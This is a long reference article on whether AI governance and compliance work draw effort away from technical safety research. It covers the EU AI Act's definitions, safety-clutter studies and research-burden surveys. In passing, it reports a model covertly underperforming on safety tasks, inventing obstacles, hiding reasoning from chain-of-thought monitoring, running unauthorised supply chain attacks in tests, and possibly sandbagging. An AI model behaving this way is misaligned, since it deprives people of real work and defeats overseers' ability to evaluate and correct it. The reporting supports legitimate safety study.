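# Does AI governance draw effort away from technical safety research?

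## What the claim says and what would make it true

Technical AI safety research studies methods for making AI systems behave as intended and for checking that they do. AI governance consists of the laws, standards, company policies and institutions that steer how people build and use AI, and the work of designing them. Both aim to reduce harm from AI, and they often share employers and funders. Some critics argue that governance draws people, money and official attention away from research and into safety policies, reports and legal definitions, while the hardest technical problems stay unsolved. This kind of effect is called crowding out, meaning that one activity shrinks because another takes resources it would otherwise have had. Others argue that rules create demand for technical research that would otherwise not exist, or that political action is in shorter supply and deserves more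 of the effort.

### Research, governance and compliance in practice

One example of technical safety research is an experiment at OpenAI. In 2026 its researchers noticed that when GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model OpenAI released that September, worked on safety tasks, it added unnecessary steps and reported obstacles that did not exist. They built a coding test with matched tasks that differed only in whether they were described as safety research or as capabilities work. Astra met about 10 percent of the hidden marking criteria when tasks were described as safety research and about 16 percent when they were described as capabilities work. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (2026), by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes these results. It also quotes Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who saw no evidence of strategy and thought a simpler explanation was that the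 model finds such tasks dubious but does not want to refuse openly.

Governance work includes choosing the compute threshold in the European Union's AI Act and deciding what developers must do when a model exceeds it. The Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" once its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it, exceeds 10^25. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, test it against simulated attackers and report serious incidents, according to the survey of policy documents in *Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024).

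Compliance work is what people do to meet a rule or commitment and to show that they have met it. A typical product is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a long public document on the model's tests and safeguards. In it OpenAI reports that Astra reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability under the company's safety framework, its published policy for assessing and reducing severe risks. OpenAI revised the card on three dates in the month of its release to explain how the alignment tests related to training, correct results from a misconfigured health evaluation, and add appendices on other products. Producing such documents takes real work. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, described that job in an essay when he resigned in October 2026, which Mowshowitz quotes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* (2026).

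The work behind a system card can also be hard to classify. Devising a new jailbreak test is research and explaining the result to the public is compliance, but the same person may do both in one afternoon. Published papers also define the categories differently. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) discusses a definition of AI safety that covers any research project aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI, which would include much governance research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counts companies' papers on safety and reliability as governance research. Under either definition, effort could shift between technical safety and governance without changing the number of papers counted.

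### Three problems that remain open

Researchers have made progress on each of the technical problems, but the problems are not close to being solved. If they were, the complaint would matter little.

One is to verify what goals a model has. This is part of alignment, the area of technical safety concerned with whether a system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. Testers can observe behaviour but must infer goals, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. A common substitute is to read the model's chain of thought, the text it produces while reasoning. OpenAI found this less informative for Astra than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because Astra had more control over that text and was less likely to put incriminating information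 in it.

Relatedly, test results are hard to interpret because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, which is some evidence that it behaves better on tasks of that kind. But Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, said of its own tests that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment", as quoted by the news outlet Transformer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran Astra in a simulated network with the model's cyber safeguards switched off. Astra completed an unauthorised supply chain attack, planting malicious code in software that others rely on, in 29.2 percent of runs. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3 percent, according to Help Net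 Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI said the main limitation of its result was the model's awareness of the simulation. It also said that detecting failures that no earlier model had shown is an "urgent and open technical question".

A second problem is to make models resist deliberate misuse. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests, but Bengio and colleagues report that users can sometimes get around the training by rephrasing a request or splitting it into innocent-looking steps. Defences have improved a great deal. In a related attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or file that the model will read. OpenAI puts Astra's average rate of successful defence against this attack at 99.79 percent, up from 96.23 percent. But an attacker can try more than once. If 1,000 attempts each had an independent 99.79 percent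 chance of failing, all of them would fail only about 12 percent of the time. (Real attempts are not independent, so this only indicates the scale.) OpenAI also reported regressions in jailbreak resistance for the later GPT-6.2 models and adjusted their refusal boundaries in response, as Mowshowitz relates in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

The third is to measure dangerous capabilities reliably. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do to judge whether it could cause serious harm. Bengio and colleagues write that many such tests fail to measure the skill they are meant to measure, and that no set of pre-release tests can cover every later use. Models can also sandbag, or perform below their ability. OpenAI conceded in Astra's system card that if the model tried to do this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

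### Three forms of the claim

People who say that governance crowds out research may have quite different losses in mind.

The narrowest form of the claim concerns a single company. Its safety staff have limited hours, and each hour they spend documenting a test, answering a regulator or checking a colleague's draft is an hour they can't spend on experiments. The most directly relevant case is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and its experience with its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

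A broader form of the claim concerns the whole field, where funders and individuals choose between supporting research and supporting policy. Some advocates of governance openly recommend the shift that critics fear. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, urges more spending on lobbying and policy work. It recommends leaving research budgets alone if possible but redirecting their funding if necessary, and it asks readers to consider changing careers. The essay is not evidence that anyone followed these recommendations.

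In the last form of the claim, critics say that government officials who work on AI spend their limited attention on the scope of laws and the wording of definitions, when they could be getting unsolved technical problems studied. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* comes close to this when it warns that hurried regulatory proposals "may distract, fail, or backfire", but its warning is broader, since a proposal can backfire without drawing effort away from research.

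Each form of the claim depends on the same conditions, the first of which is a limited pool of people and money. If a company can hire a report writer without giving up a researcher, or if a foundation's policy grants come from donors who would never have paid for research, then governance can grow without taking anything from safety research. The supply of experienced safety researchers is plausibly fixed over a few months but much less so over several years, as training programmes and higher salaries bring in new people. A claim that holds for the weeks before a product launch may therefore be false over a decade.

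The people in the pool must also be able to do either job. This seems most likely inside companies, where the person who ran an evaluation is often the only one who can explain its weaknesses. It is much less clear across the field. A contributor to *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, complains that very few technical people are willing to reconsider their careers for governance, or know how to, and that advanced training is scarce. If so, few researchers are leaving, and crowding out through careers must be small. But this is one participant's impression, and money moves more easily than skills do. In government, some staff could do either job, but most could not. An institute such as AISI employs people who could either test models or advise on the text of a law, while a parliamentary lawyer who drafts definitions would not otherwise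 have studied the inside of a neural network.

Finally, the new work must be worth less than the work it replaced. A researcher who spends a month turning a vague legal duty into a test that catches a dangerous model loses a month of research, but may reduce risk more than that research would have. Critics and defenders of governance often agree on how researchers spent their time but disagree on which work was worth more, so counting hours cannot settle the dispute.

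### Why growth in compliance work proves little

AI governance has grown. Reuel and colleagues cite a count of AI-related laws that rises from one in 2016 to 28 by 2023, and Bengio and colleagues found that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Neither figure measures research effort. The people who wrote those laws and frameworks may have come from laboratories, from law firms or straight from university, and research lost people only if some of them came from laboratories.

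Shares mislead in a similar way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a field has 100 technical researchers and 25 people in governance, so 80 percent of the field does technical research. Some years later it has 300 technical researchers and 200 people in governance. The number of researchers has tripled, but their share has fallen to 60 percent. Someone who looked only at the share would wrongly report that technical research had declined.

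But a rising total does not refute the claim either. If 40 of the 200 governance staff would have become researchers without the policy jobs, the field has 300 researchers instead of 340 because of governance, even though the total rose. The relevant comparison is with what the same people and money would have done otherwise, and published headcounts only record where people work.

### Counting the hours

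The following bookkeeping is this reference's own. Let C be the hours of compliance work that a rule or commitment brings about. Let s be the drawn share, the fraction of those hours worked by people who would otherwise have done technical safety research. Let i be the hours of induced research per hour of compliance work, where induced research means technical safety research that happens because the rule or commitment created a need for it. Research then loses C × s hours and gains C × i hours, so that

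net change in research hours = C × (i − s).

The effect is negative when s is larger than i and positive when i is larger than s. The amount of compliance work, C, determines only the size of the effect.

A rule might cause 10,000 hours of compliance work and induce 0.1 hours of research for each of those hours. In one company the safety researchers write the reports, and the drawn share is 0.3. It is well below 1 because other staff do part of the work and some of the researchers would otherwise have spent the time preparing a product launch. Another company hires lawyers to write the reports, but its researchers still have to answer the lawyers' questions, so the drawn share is 0.02.

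| Who writes the reports | C | i | s | Research lost | Research induced | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3,000 | 1,000 | −2,000 |
| Newly hired lawyers | 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 200 | 1,000 | +800 |

At 2,000 working hours a year, the first company loses a year of one full-time researcher's work and the second gains two-fifths of that, though both follow the same rule and do the same amount of paperwork.

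These values are illustrative, and i is probably the harder of the two to estimate. Reuel and colleagues give good reason to think that rules create a need for research. For instance, the EU's AI Act and a 2023 US executive order (revoked in January 2025) both told developers to report large models, but Reuel and colleagues found no method for verifying that someone is training one. Such a need counts towards i only if it leads to research, and they call for that research but don't measure how much of it followed. Research that a company would have done anyway should not count either. OpenAI, for example, has commercial reasons to make its models harder to attack, whatever the law requires.

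The formula leaves out a lot, most importantly that some hours are worth more than others. In the lawyers' case, research gains 1,000 hours and loses 200, but the company still has a net loss if a lost hour was worth more than five induced ones. That could happen if the lost hours belonged to a senior researcher and the induced ones went to routine testing. The researchers' case is a net gain only if an induced hour is worth more than three lost ones.

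Research induced by governance may also address a different problem from the research it replaces. A duty to test models against simulated attackers will most readily lead to funding for work on misuse. If the hours lost to governance would have gone into verifying models' goals, total research hours can rise while work on the problem that the critics care about most declines. The LessWrong contributor points out that the EU's rules do mention "alignment with human intent" as a factor in regulating systemic risks, but it is unclear whether such a phrase leads anyone to fund research on it.

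Some of the burden of regulation doesn't show up in compliance hours. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, an essay on AI regulation, gives the example of Facebook's legal department, about 2,000 people in a workforce of 80,000. The essay argues that the department strains the business far more than its 2.5 percent share of the staff suggests, but allows that the harm the department prevents may justify this. It doesn't measure the effect, but the mechanism is familiar, since a researcher who waits a week for approval loses time that isn't recorded as compliance hours.

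Counting lost research hours works least well when the claim is about governments. An official who spends a month on the wording of a compute threshold takes no hours away from research. If anything is lost, it is a grant programme or a testing contract that nobody in the ministry had time to set up.

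## Before 2021: compliance work in older fields and the first AI ethics guidelines

Employers, factories and university scientists dealt with compliance work long before AI developers did, and researchers have studied the burden it places on them. These studies show how a rule can take up time without serving its purpose, and they give some idea of how large the drawn share and induced research can be. Few of them concern safety research, however, so they cannot settle the dispute about AI. Critics of the ethics guidelines of 2016 to 2020, the first documents meant to guide AI development, also complained about diversion, but they mostly thought the guidelines were displacing law.

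### How compliance comes apart from its purpose

The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) offer one influential explanation in *Institutionalized Organizations*. They distinguish an organisation's formal structure, meaning its departments, programmes, policies and official goals, from what its members do each day. They argue that many organisations adopt formal structures because public opinion, the professions and the courts treat them as proper, whereas earlier theorists had assumed that organisations adopt them because they coordinate work efficiently. Meyer and Rowan call the beliefs behind such structures myths, because people take them for granted without checking whether the structures work. An organisation that conforms gains legitimacy, which brings it resources and a better chance of survival even if its output doesn't improve.

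But conformity interferes with the work. General rules fit many particular cases badly, and strict inspection would only create a public record of the mismatch. Organisations therefore tend to let their daily work diverge from their formal structure, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Managers leave professionals to solve practical problems informally, state goals vaguely and turn inspection into a ceremony. In one of their examples, hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates.

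Under the theory, this should be more common where outsiders cannot easily judge the output. Customers and governments can inspect each car a manufacturer sells, but they cannot assess a high school's graduates in the same way. Meyer and Rowan put research and development units in the same category as schools. AI safety plausibly belongs in that category too, because a model's goals are hard to verify. If so, the public and regulators will judge a developer partly by whether it has a safety team, a safety framework and a system card.

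The theory's implications for research time are less clear. If paperwork were fully decoupled from research, a separate office would write the reports and the experiments would go on as before. The drawn share would be close to zero, although the rule would achieve little. Researchers probably lose the most time in intermediate cases, where the documents require their knowledge but don't affect their decisions. Meyer and Rowan's article is theoretical and supports its propositions with illustrations rather than measurements of time.

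The sociologist Lauren Edelman applied similar ideas to employment law. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Act did not clearly define discrimination, so employers had to work out for themselves what compliance meant, according to *Organizations and Law*, a Talking About Organizations podcast page on her work. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), Edelman used a national survey of 346 organisations to study how they created antidiscrimination offices and rules. She argued that employers first created them as visible symbols of compliance, and that these symbols gradually shaped what people took the law to require.

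This is the origin of the idea of symbolic compliance, which means adopting the policies, reports and other formal measures a rule requires without changing the practice the rule was meant to change. An outsider who knows only that a company has an antidiscrimination office cannot tell whether the office is symbolic or whether its staff take the job seriously and have changed how the company hires.

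Edelman, Erlanger and Lande (1991), in *Employers' Handling of Discrimination Complaints*, examined internal complaint procedures. Employers cannot forbid staff to take a complaint to a court or government agency, but they can encourage them to use a company procedure instead. In a 1993 article, the same researchers reported from interviews that complaint handlers tended to recast discrimination claims as ordinary management problems. The researchers thought this might extend the law's reach into everyday management but might also weaken employees' legal rights.

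The size of such effects remained unclear. According to the summary of a later research grant to Edelman, listed in the grants database Grantome, existing research gave few clues about whether internal legal structures influenced employees to assert their rights. This literature also doesn't measure how much of the compliance effort was drawn away from research. Personnel managers and lawyers presumably did most of the compliance work, and few of them would otherwise have been researching discrimination. Edelman was concerned that the purpose of the law would be undermined, which can happen even if nobody is diverted from other work.

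### Safety work and the safety of work

Researchers who study industrial accidents have asked a question closer to the one about AI, which is whether people whose job is to reduce risk spend their time doing so. In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, Rae and Provan (2019) define safety work as activity whose primary purpose is to manage safety, such as audits, forms and training, and the safety of work as the prevention of injury. Prevention is extremely hard to measure, so organisations offer evidence of safety work instead. Rae and Provan conclude that safety work is primarily a performance for others and may or may not also prevent injuries.

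They don't conclude that organisations should stop. A company that did no safety work could not convince its stakeholders that it was doing enough, and so could not stay in business. Something similar may be true of an AI developer whose customers and regulators expect safety reports. It might be unable to have a research team at all unless its researchers spent time on those reports. If so, comparing it with a world in which the same researchers are employed but write no reports would overstate the research time lost.

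Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, studied how safety staff spend their days. They interviewed 12 mid-level and senior safety professionals every month for six months, and an embedded researcher observed work for more than 240 hours. The staff did administrative and social tasks and tasks that demonstrated safety to others, and often could not say what a task was for. The study found no work by these professionals aimed at reducing risks to workers. However, the sample was small, and more junior staff may do more of the practical work. Less paperwork also may not have led the professionals to reduce risks, because physical safety work was organisationally difficult for them and line managers' objectives took priority over their advice.

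Rae, Provan and colleagues coined the term safety clutter for procedures, documents, roles and activities that exist in the name of safety but do not make operations safer. *Safety clutter*, a June 2026 study of construction by Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, summarises the original account of how clutter arises. Organisations duplicate activities, apply rules outside the setting they were meant for, and specify simple precautions in excessive detail. They also find it easier to add a safety task than to remove one. Accidents and outside demands often lead them to add work, but they rarely have occasion to ask which work they could drop.

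In *Safety clutter and what to do about it*, a talk for an Australian workplace safety regulator, Provan (2020) describes a mine where workers filled out a card before each job to identify hazards. Managers told him the system worked because everyone filled out the cards. He and the managers then went through a month's worth, about 8,000 cards, and found two that identified a hazard. The same worker had written both, on consecutive days, because a machine was broken. On the third day it was still broken, but the job had to be done, so the worker did it and went back to ticking the boxes.

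Provan also points out that another group might use the same card to discuss a job and change how they do it, which would take the same time but have very different value. Raheemy and colleagues make a similar distinction after holding three focus groups and observing 11 building sites. Some clutter is worthless in any form, they say, but much of it is useful activity that is badly designed, too long or hard to use. A team that removed all of it would therefore lose some protection that better design could have kept.

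For *Decluttering Safety* (2025), Lim, Lingard and colleagues interviewed 18 people from across Australian construction, including contractors, clients, unions and regulators. A union representative complained of 32-page descriptions of how to do a job safely. An employers' representative said that such documents had become so long that companies added a separate card covering the same hazards for workers to fill in. A contractor reported four or five external auditors in a year, each with a different view of what the safety system should contain, so the contractor's staff kept revising the system to satisfy them.

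These accounts are good evidence that safety staff and workers find much of their paperwork useless, but weaker evidence that it causes harm. Provan says that clutter makes organisations less safe, but Raheemy and colleagues write that a direct causal link to serious injuries still needs more evidence. Lim and colleagues note that nobody has tested what happens when companies remove supposedly useless practices. *Unlocking increased productivity, cost savings and work satisfaction through safety decluttering*, an article in the industry magazine Water Source, describes a trial on an Australian water renewal programme that reported higher productivity after supervisors' paperwork was cut, but the trial covered only one programme, and the work was highly repetitive.

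If AI developers accumulate clutter in the same way, their compliance hours will tend to grow without a matching gain in safety. This would strengthen the case that the extra hours are worth little, but not that they are taken from research.

### University scientists' lost research time

The best-known figures on research time come from the Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of US federal agencies and research institutions that works to reduce the administrative burden of federal grants. It surveyed principal investigators, the scientists who lead funded projects, in 2005, 2012 and 2018. *2012 Faculty Workload Survey* (Schneider, Ness and colleagues, 2014) reports that investigators estimated that 42 percent of their research time on federal projects went to meeting requirements instead of active research. It describes the 2005 results as remarkably similar, and the figure in the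 2018 survey was about 44 percent.

The 42 percent covers several activities, some of which have little to do with regulation:

| Activity | Share of research time on federal projects, 2012 (percent) |
|---|---|
| Preparing proposals | 15.4 |
| Administration before the award | 5.7 |
| Administration after the award | 13.6 |
| Preparing reports | 7.6 |
| Active research | 57.7 |

Writing proposals accounts for more than a third of scientists' time away from active research. They write proposals to win funding, and planning an experiment is part of research even when a funder asks for the plan. Without proposals, the total falls to about 27 percent, which still includes managing a project's budget and staff, work that someone would have to do whatever the rules were.

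Comparing investigators gives a better idea of how much time additional rules take. The 6 percent who reported relatively few systematic administrative requirements still estimated that they spent 31 percent of their time on things other than active research, such as proposals and reports. The quarter with the heaviest load faced at least two further sets of requirements, for instance on human subjects and laboratory safety, and estimated 46 percent. The difference of 15 percentage points is a rough estimate of the effect of the additional rules, because workload also varied with the field, the type of project and the size of the grant.

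Investigators in the survey also thought that adequate administrative help would cut their administrative time by about 27 percent, returning roughly four hours a week to research. By that estimate, they would still have to do nearly three quarters of the administrative work themselves. If AI evaluations are similar, hiring report writers will reduce the share of time drawn away from research but will not bring it near zero.

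However, the survey cannot show what share of administrative time would otherwise have gone to research. Investigators reported how they divided their research time, so every hour of administration counted as an hour lost to research. Without the administration, some of those hours would have gone to teaching, other projects or going home earlier. The survey also covered only project leaders. Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers probably do less administration, and if so, a laboratory as a whole loses a smaller share of its time than its leader does.

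The estimates are also open to doubt. In 2012, 13,453 investigators responded, 26 percent of those invited. The rate was about the same in 2005. *The FDP Faculty Burden Survey* (Rockwell, 2009) reports that 6,081 of 23,325 invited scientists responded that year, though Schneider and colleagues give 6,295. People annoyed by paperwork may be more willing to answer a survey about it, although the busiest may not have had time. The answers were also estimates, with no diaries or records to check them against. Most respondents in 2012 agreed that their administrative workload had grown over the previous five or six years, yet the average share of time it took was almost the same as in 2005. Both could be true if scientists were working longer hours overall, but they may also have misjudged the trend.

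Finally, the surveys measured the time that requirements took, but could not measure benefits such as preventing harm. Reviews of research on human and animal subjects took by far the most time for the investigators who needed them. Many respondents doubted that federal requirements were worth the time, but patients in a clinical trial might disagree. Slides from the National Academies that discuss the 2018 survey list a similar problem in research administration, which is that compliance with rules is easier to measure than the success of research.

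### Environmental rules and company research

Economists have tried to measure whether regulation encourages or displaces research in polluting industries. Much of their work responds to Michael Porter, a business scholar who argued in the early 1990s that well-designed environmental rules push companies to innovate, sometimes enough to repay the cost of complying. Sceptics replied that companies would probably take the money for compliance out of research and investment.

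In *Environmental Regulation and Innovation* (1997), Jaffe and Palmer used data from the 1970s and 1980s to compare US manufacturing industries' spending on pollution control with their later spending on research and development (R&D). After they accounted for fixed differences between industries, a 1 percent rise in compliance spending was associated with a rise of about 0.15 percent in R&D spending. They found little evidence that compliance spending affected the number of successful patent applications.

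Jaffe and Palmer measured total R&D, so their estimate is already net of any research that compliance displaced. It corresponds to i − s, induced research minus the drawn share, measured in money instead of hours. Suppose a hypothetical industry spends $100 million a year on compliance and $200 million on R&D. If compliance spending rises by 10 percent, or $10 million, R&D rises by 1.5 percent, or $3 million. The industry gains 30 cents of research for each additional dollar of compliance. An industry with a smaller research budget would gain less.

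This is the most favourable of the three results for defenders of regulation, but the study is observational, so something else, such as new technology, may have raised both kinds of spending. The study also found no effect on patents, perhaps because the additional research was routine engineering to meet the rules, or because companies did not patent what they found. Similarly, an AI testing requirement might increase a safety team's budget without producing any new method.

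In *Environmental Regulation, Investment Timing, and Technology Choice* (1998), Gray and Shadbegian used census data on US paper mills to compare investment in pollution control with investment in production. Mills that invested more in pollution control over the period invested less in production, by about $1.88 for each dollar spent on pollution control. Part of this reduction arose because companies moved investment to their other mills, where requirements were less strict. In estimates that gave less weight to such moves, the reduction was about 99 cents per dollar.

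The second figure would correspond to a drawn share of almost exactly 1, though for capital rather than research. A mill's owner can spend a given dollar on either kind of equipment, but a company cannot as easily turn a lawyer into an engineer. The difference between the two estimates also shows that a study of a single mill would have counted some investment as lost when it had only moved to another site. A study of one AI company could make the same mistake if researchers who dislike its paperwork leave and do similar research elsewhere.

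The third study, Kneller and Manderson's *Environmental regulations and innovation activity in UK manufacturing industries* (2012), separates environmental research from other research. It uses data on British industries from 2000 to 2006 to estimate how research responded to the costs of pollution control, allowing for the possibility that innovation also affects those costs. Higher costs led to more environmental R&D but not to more R&D in total, which Kneller and Manderson took as evidence that environmental R&D may crowd out other R&D. They found no crowding out between environmental and other capital investment, which differs from the result for American paper mills. The period is short, and data on whole industries cannot show which company gave up which project.

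This gives little support to the claim about AI, because the research that grew served the rule's purpose and only other research may have shrunk. The closest equivalent in AI would be a safety rule that moved researchers from making models more capable to making them safer. Critics of AI governance fear that it reduces safety research. The environmental equivalent would be pollution reporting that reduced research on pollution control, but Kneller and Manderson found that such research increased.

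The environmental results are more encouraging for AI problems with a measurable target, such as resistance to jailbreaks, than for alignment. A factory can measure the sulphur leaving its chimney, so regulators can set a limit and leave engineers to find a cheap way of meeting it. There is no equally reliable way to measure a model's goals, so rules about goals are more likely to require documents, which companies can produce without new research.

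### The AI ethics guidelines of 2016 to 2020

AI developers had very little formal compliance work before 2021, but they did have many ethical guidelines. In *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), Jobin, Ienca and Vayena collected 84 documents that set out ethical principles for AI, most of them released after 2016. Companies and government agencies had each issued about a fifth of them. Transparency was the most common principle and appeared in 73 documents, but no principle appeared in all 84. Even when documents used the same word for a principle, their definitions and requirements often differed.

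In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), Brent Mittelstadt, a philosopher and ethicist of technology, explained why such principles might have little effect. Many of the guidelines resembled the principles of medical ethics, but he argued that medicine has supports that AI development lacks. Doctors share the aim of promoting the patient's health, and their profession's long history has produced detailed norms. They have tested ways to turn principles into practice, and they can lose their licence or be taken to court if they violate them. AI developers mostly work for companies whose interests may conflict with those of users, and few face comparable sanctions. Mittelstadt also reported a more cynical interpretation that industry supported ethics initiatives to delay regulation and keep the debate on abstract problems and technical solutions.

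On that interpretation, technical work is part of the distraction. Some critics at the time thought companies preferred to discuss things like a mathematical measure of fairness because it made a political question look like an engineering problem. Their complaint is almost the reverse of the later one that legal and political questions distract from engineering problems.

Thilo Hagendorff compared 22 guidelines in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2020). He argued that ethics has no way to enforce its demands, and that companies' guidelines can give legislators the impression that self-regulation is enough and specific laws are unnecessary. He also found that most of the guidelines covered accountability, privacy and fairness, for which engineers can offer technical fixes. The guidelines may have induced research on these topics, but researchers were working on privacy and fairness before most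 of the guidelines appeared, so the research may instead have influenced the guidelines. Almost all the guidelines implied that technical solutions existed, but only two contained any real technical explanation. This suggests that technical researchers spent little time writing them, and therefore that the drawn share was small.

The sharpest criticism came from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the European Commission's expert group on AI. Only four of the group's 52 members were ethicists, by his count. In April 2019 he published *Ethics washing made in Europe* in the German newspaper Der Tagesspiegel. He and a colleague had drafted a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out, including lethal autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens by the state, and AI systems that people can no longer understand and control. Other members objected, and the final guidelines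 described "critical concerns" instead of prohibitions. Metzinger accused industry of cultivating ethical debates to buy time, distract the public and prevent or delay effective regulation. He still thought the guidelines were the best in the world at the time.

His account is that of someone who lost an argument in a committee, and it doesn't prove that companies intended a delay. But it's clear what he thought was at stake. He wanted binding limits, and he wanted universities and civil society to take the ethical debate back from industry. He did not complain that the group's work kept anyone from technical research. (His proposed ban on uncontrollable AI would have needed such research, since an inspector would have to determine whether people could control a given system.)

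*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) describes an experiment with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. The researchers showed some of them the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, and asked all of them how they would act in 11 hypothetical situations. They found no statistically significant difference between the two groups' answers.

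This result supports the view that principles alone change little, though only for brief exposure to a general code and for hypothetical cases. A company that reviewed decisions against its code and disciplined people who broke it might get a different result. The result is also not evidence for or against crowding out, since reading a code takes a developer a few minutes. Such experiments remain rare. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of AI practitioners, of which two were controlled experiments.

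These critics therefore agreed with later sceptics of AI governance that a document can give a false impression of progress, but most of them wanted more law as the remedy. It is hard to establish whether the guidelines delayed legislation. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two years after its expert group published its guidelines, and the proposal included a ban on some social scoring by public authorities.

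## 2021 to 2026: the effort to define AI and dangerous models in law

Regulators cannot enforce a ban on social scoring by AI until they know which systems count as AI. The European Union took more than three years to write that definition into law, and then needed guidelines to explain it. Meanwhile, developers released general-purpose models that the European Commission had not anticipated when it proposed the law in April 2021, so lawmakers had to define those too. If work on definitions draws officials' attention away from getting technical problems studied, the effect should be easiest to find in this work.

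### What counts as an AI system

The 2021 proposal defined AI by the techniques that went into it. An AI system was software that pursued objectives set by humans, generated outputs such as predictions or decisions, and used at least one technique from an annex. The annex had three groups:

- machine learning, including deep learning
- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems, which apply rules written down by human specialists
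- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods

Most of the dispute was about breadth. The last group included methods that statisticians and engineers had used for decades, so the definition, read literally, could cover a program that fitted a line to sales figures. Companies and several governments feared that the law would cover ordinary software. Defenders of a broad definition replied that a simple scoring formula can wrongly deny someone a benefit just as a neural network can.

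In December 2022 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, dropped the annex and kept only machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches. The European Parliament's June 2023 version named no techniques and stayed close to the definition used by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. In December 2023 negotiators agreed on a text that also followed the OECD definition.

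Under the final Article 3(1), an AI system is machine-based, has some degree of autonomy and may adapt after deployment. It has explicit or implicit objectives and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. Whether a system qualifies now depends largely on the word "infers". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) interpret that word at length. The definition began to apply on 2 February 2025. The Commission approved the guidelines in draft four days later and formally adopted them on 29 July, more than four years after the original proposal.

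The Commission's guidelines exclude several kinds of software that infer only in a limited way or not at all, such as a program that predicts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average, a spreadsheet without AI features, and machine learning used only to speed up an established physics simulation. But the boundary is still unclear in places. The guidelines list "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques, yet exclude a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores positions by fixed rules. They give early expert systems for medical diagnosis as a prominent example of AI, but later refer to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems". They also treat many years of use as one sign that optimisation software falls outside the definition, though this has little to do with the harm the software could cause.

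The European Commission accepts that nobody can draw up a complete list of which systems meet the AI Act's definition of an AI system. Its guidelines on the definition are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission also says that the vast majority of systems that meet the definition will face no requirements under the Act.

The long dispute over how to define AI hardly mattered for the safety of advanced models. Large language models rely on machine learning, so they would have counted as AI under every version of the definition from 2021 onwards. The hard cases were regression formulas and rule-based programs, and few of the people who argued about them would otherwise have been working on alignment.

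The definition touches on alignment in its reference to a system's objectives. The Commission describes implicit objectives as goals that people may deduce from a system's behaviour or underlying assumptions, and it notes that a system's objectives can differ from the purpose its provider intended. Alignment researchers want to know what those objectives are, but a lawyer applying Article 3(1) only has to establish that the system has some. The drafters could therefore finish the definition without any progress on the research problem.

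### General-purpose models and systemic risk

The 2021 proposal mostly regulated AI by its intended use, such as selecting job applicants. This worked badly for large language models, which have no single use. The Council and the Parliament therefore added a chapter on general-purpose AI models, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by the European Parliament's research service. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy still opposed binding rules for such models and preferred codes of conduct. The compromise reached a month later put modest duties on all general-purpose models and heavier ones on those with "systemic risk".

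Under the Act, a general-purpose AI model displays "significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can be built into many other products. Companies cannot easily check their models against this definition, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a numerical test. A model normally qualifies if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

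The test is only indicative. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP to transcribe speech passes it but is not a general-purpose model if it can only transcribe. A model below the threshold can qualify if it is unusually general.

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, gives 10^22 FLOP as an earlier proposal. The Commission explained in a footnote why it raised the threshold tenfold. It had based the earlier figure on models with roughly a billion parameters, the values a model learns in training, and some of these came from academic groups or non-profits that built them only for research. Officials decided that these research models were unrepresentative and removed them from the sample. The threshold therefore reflects a judgement about whom the law should cover as well as a technical fact about models.

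The eight models that remained in the sample also show that training compute is only loosely related to model size. One had 3.8 billion parameters and used about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the threshold. Another had only 600 million parameters but used 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because its developer trained it on 11 times as much text.

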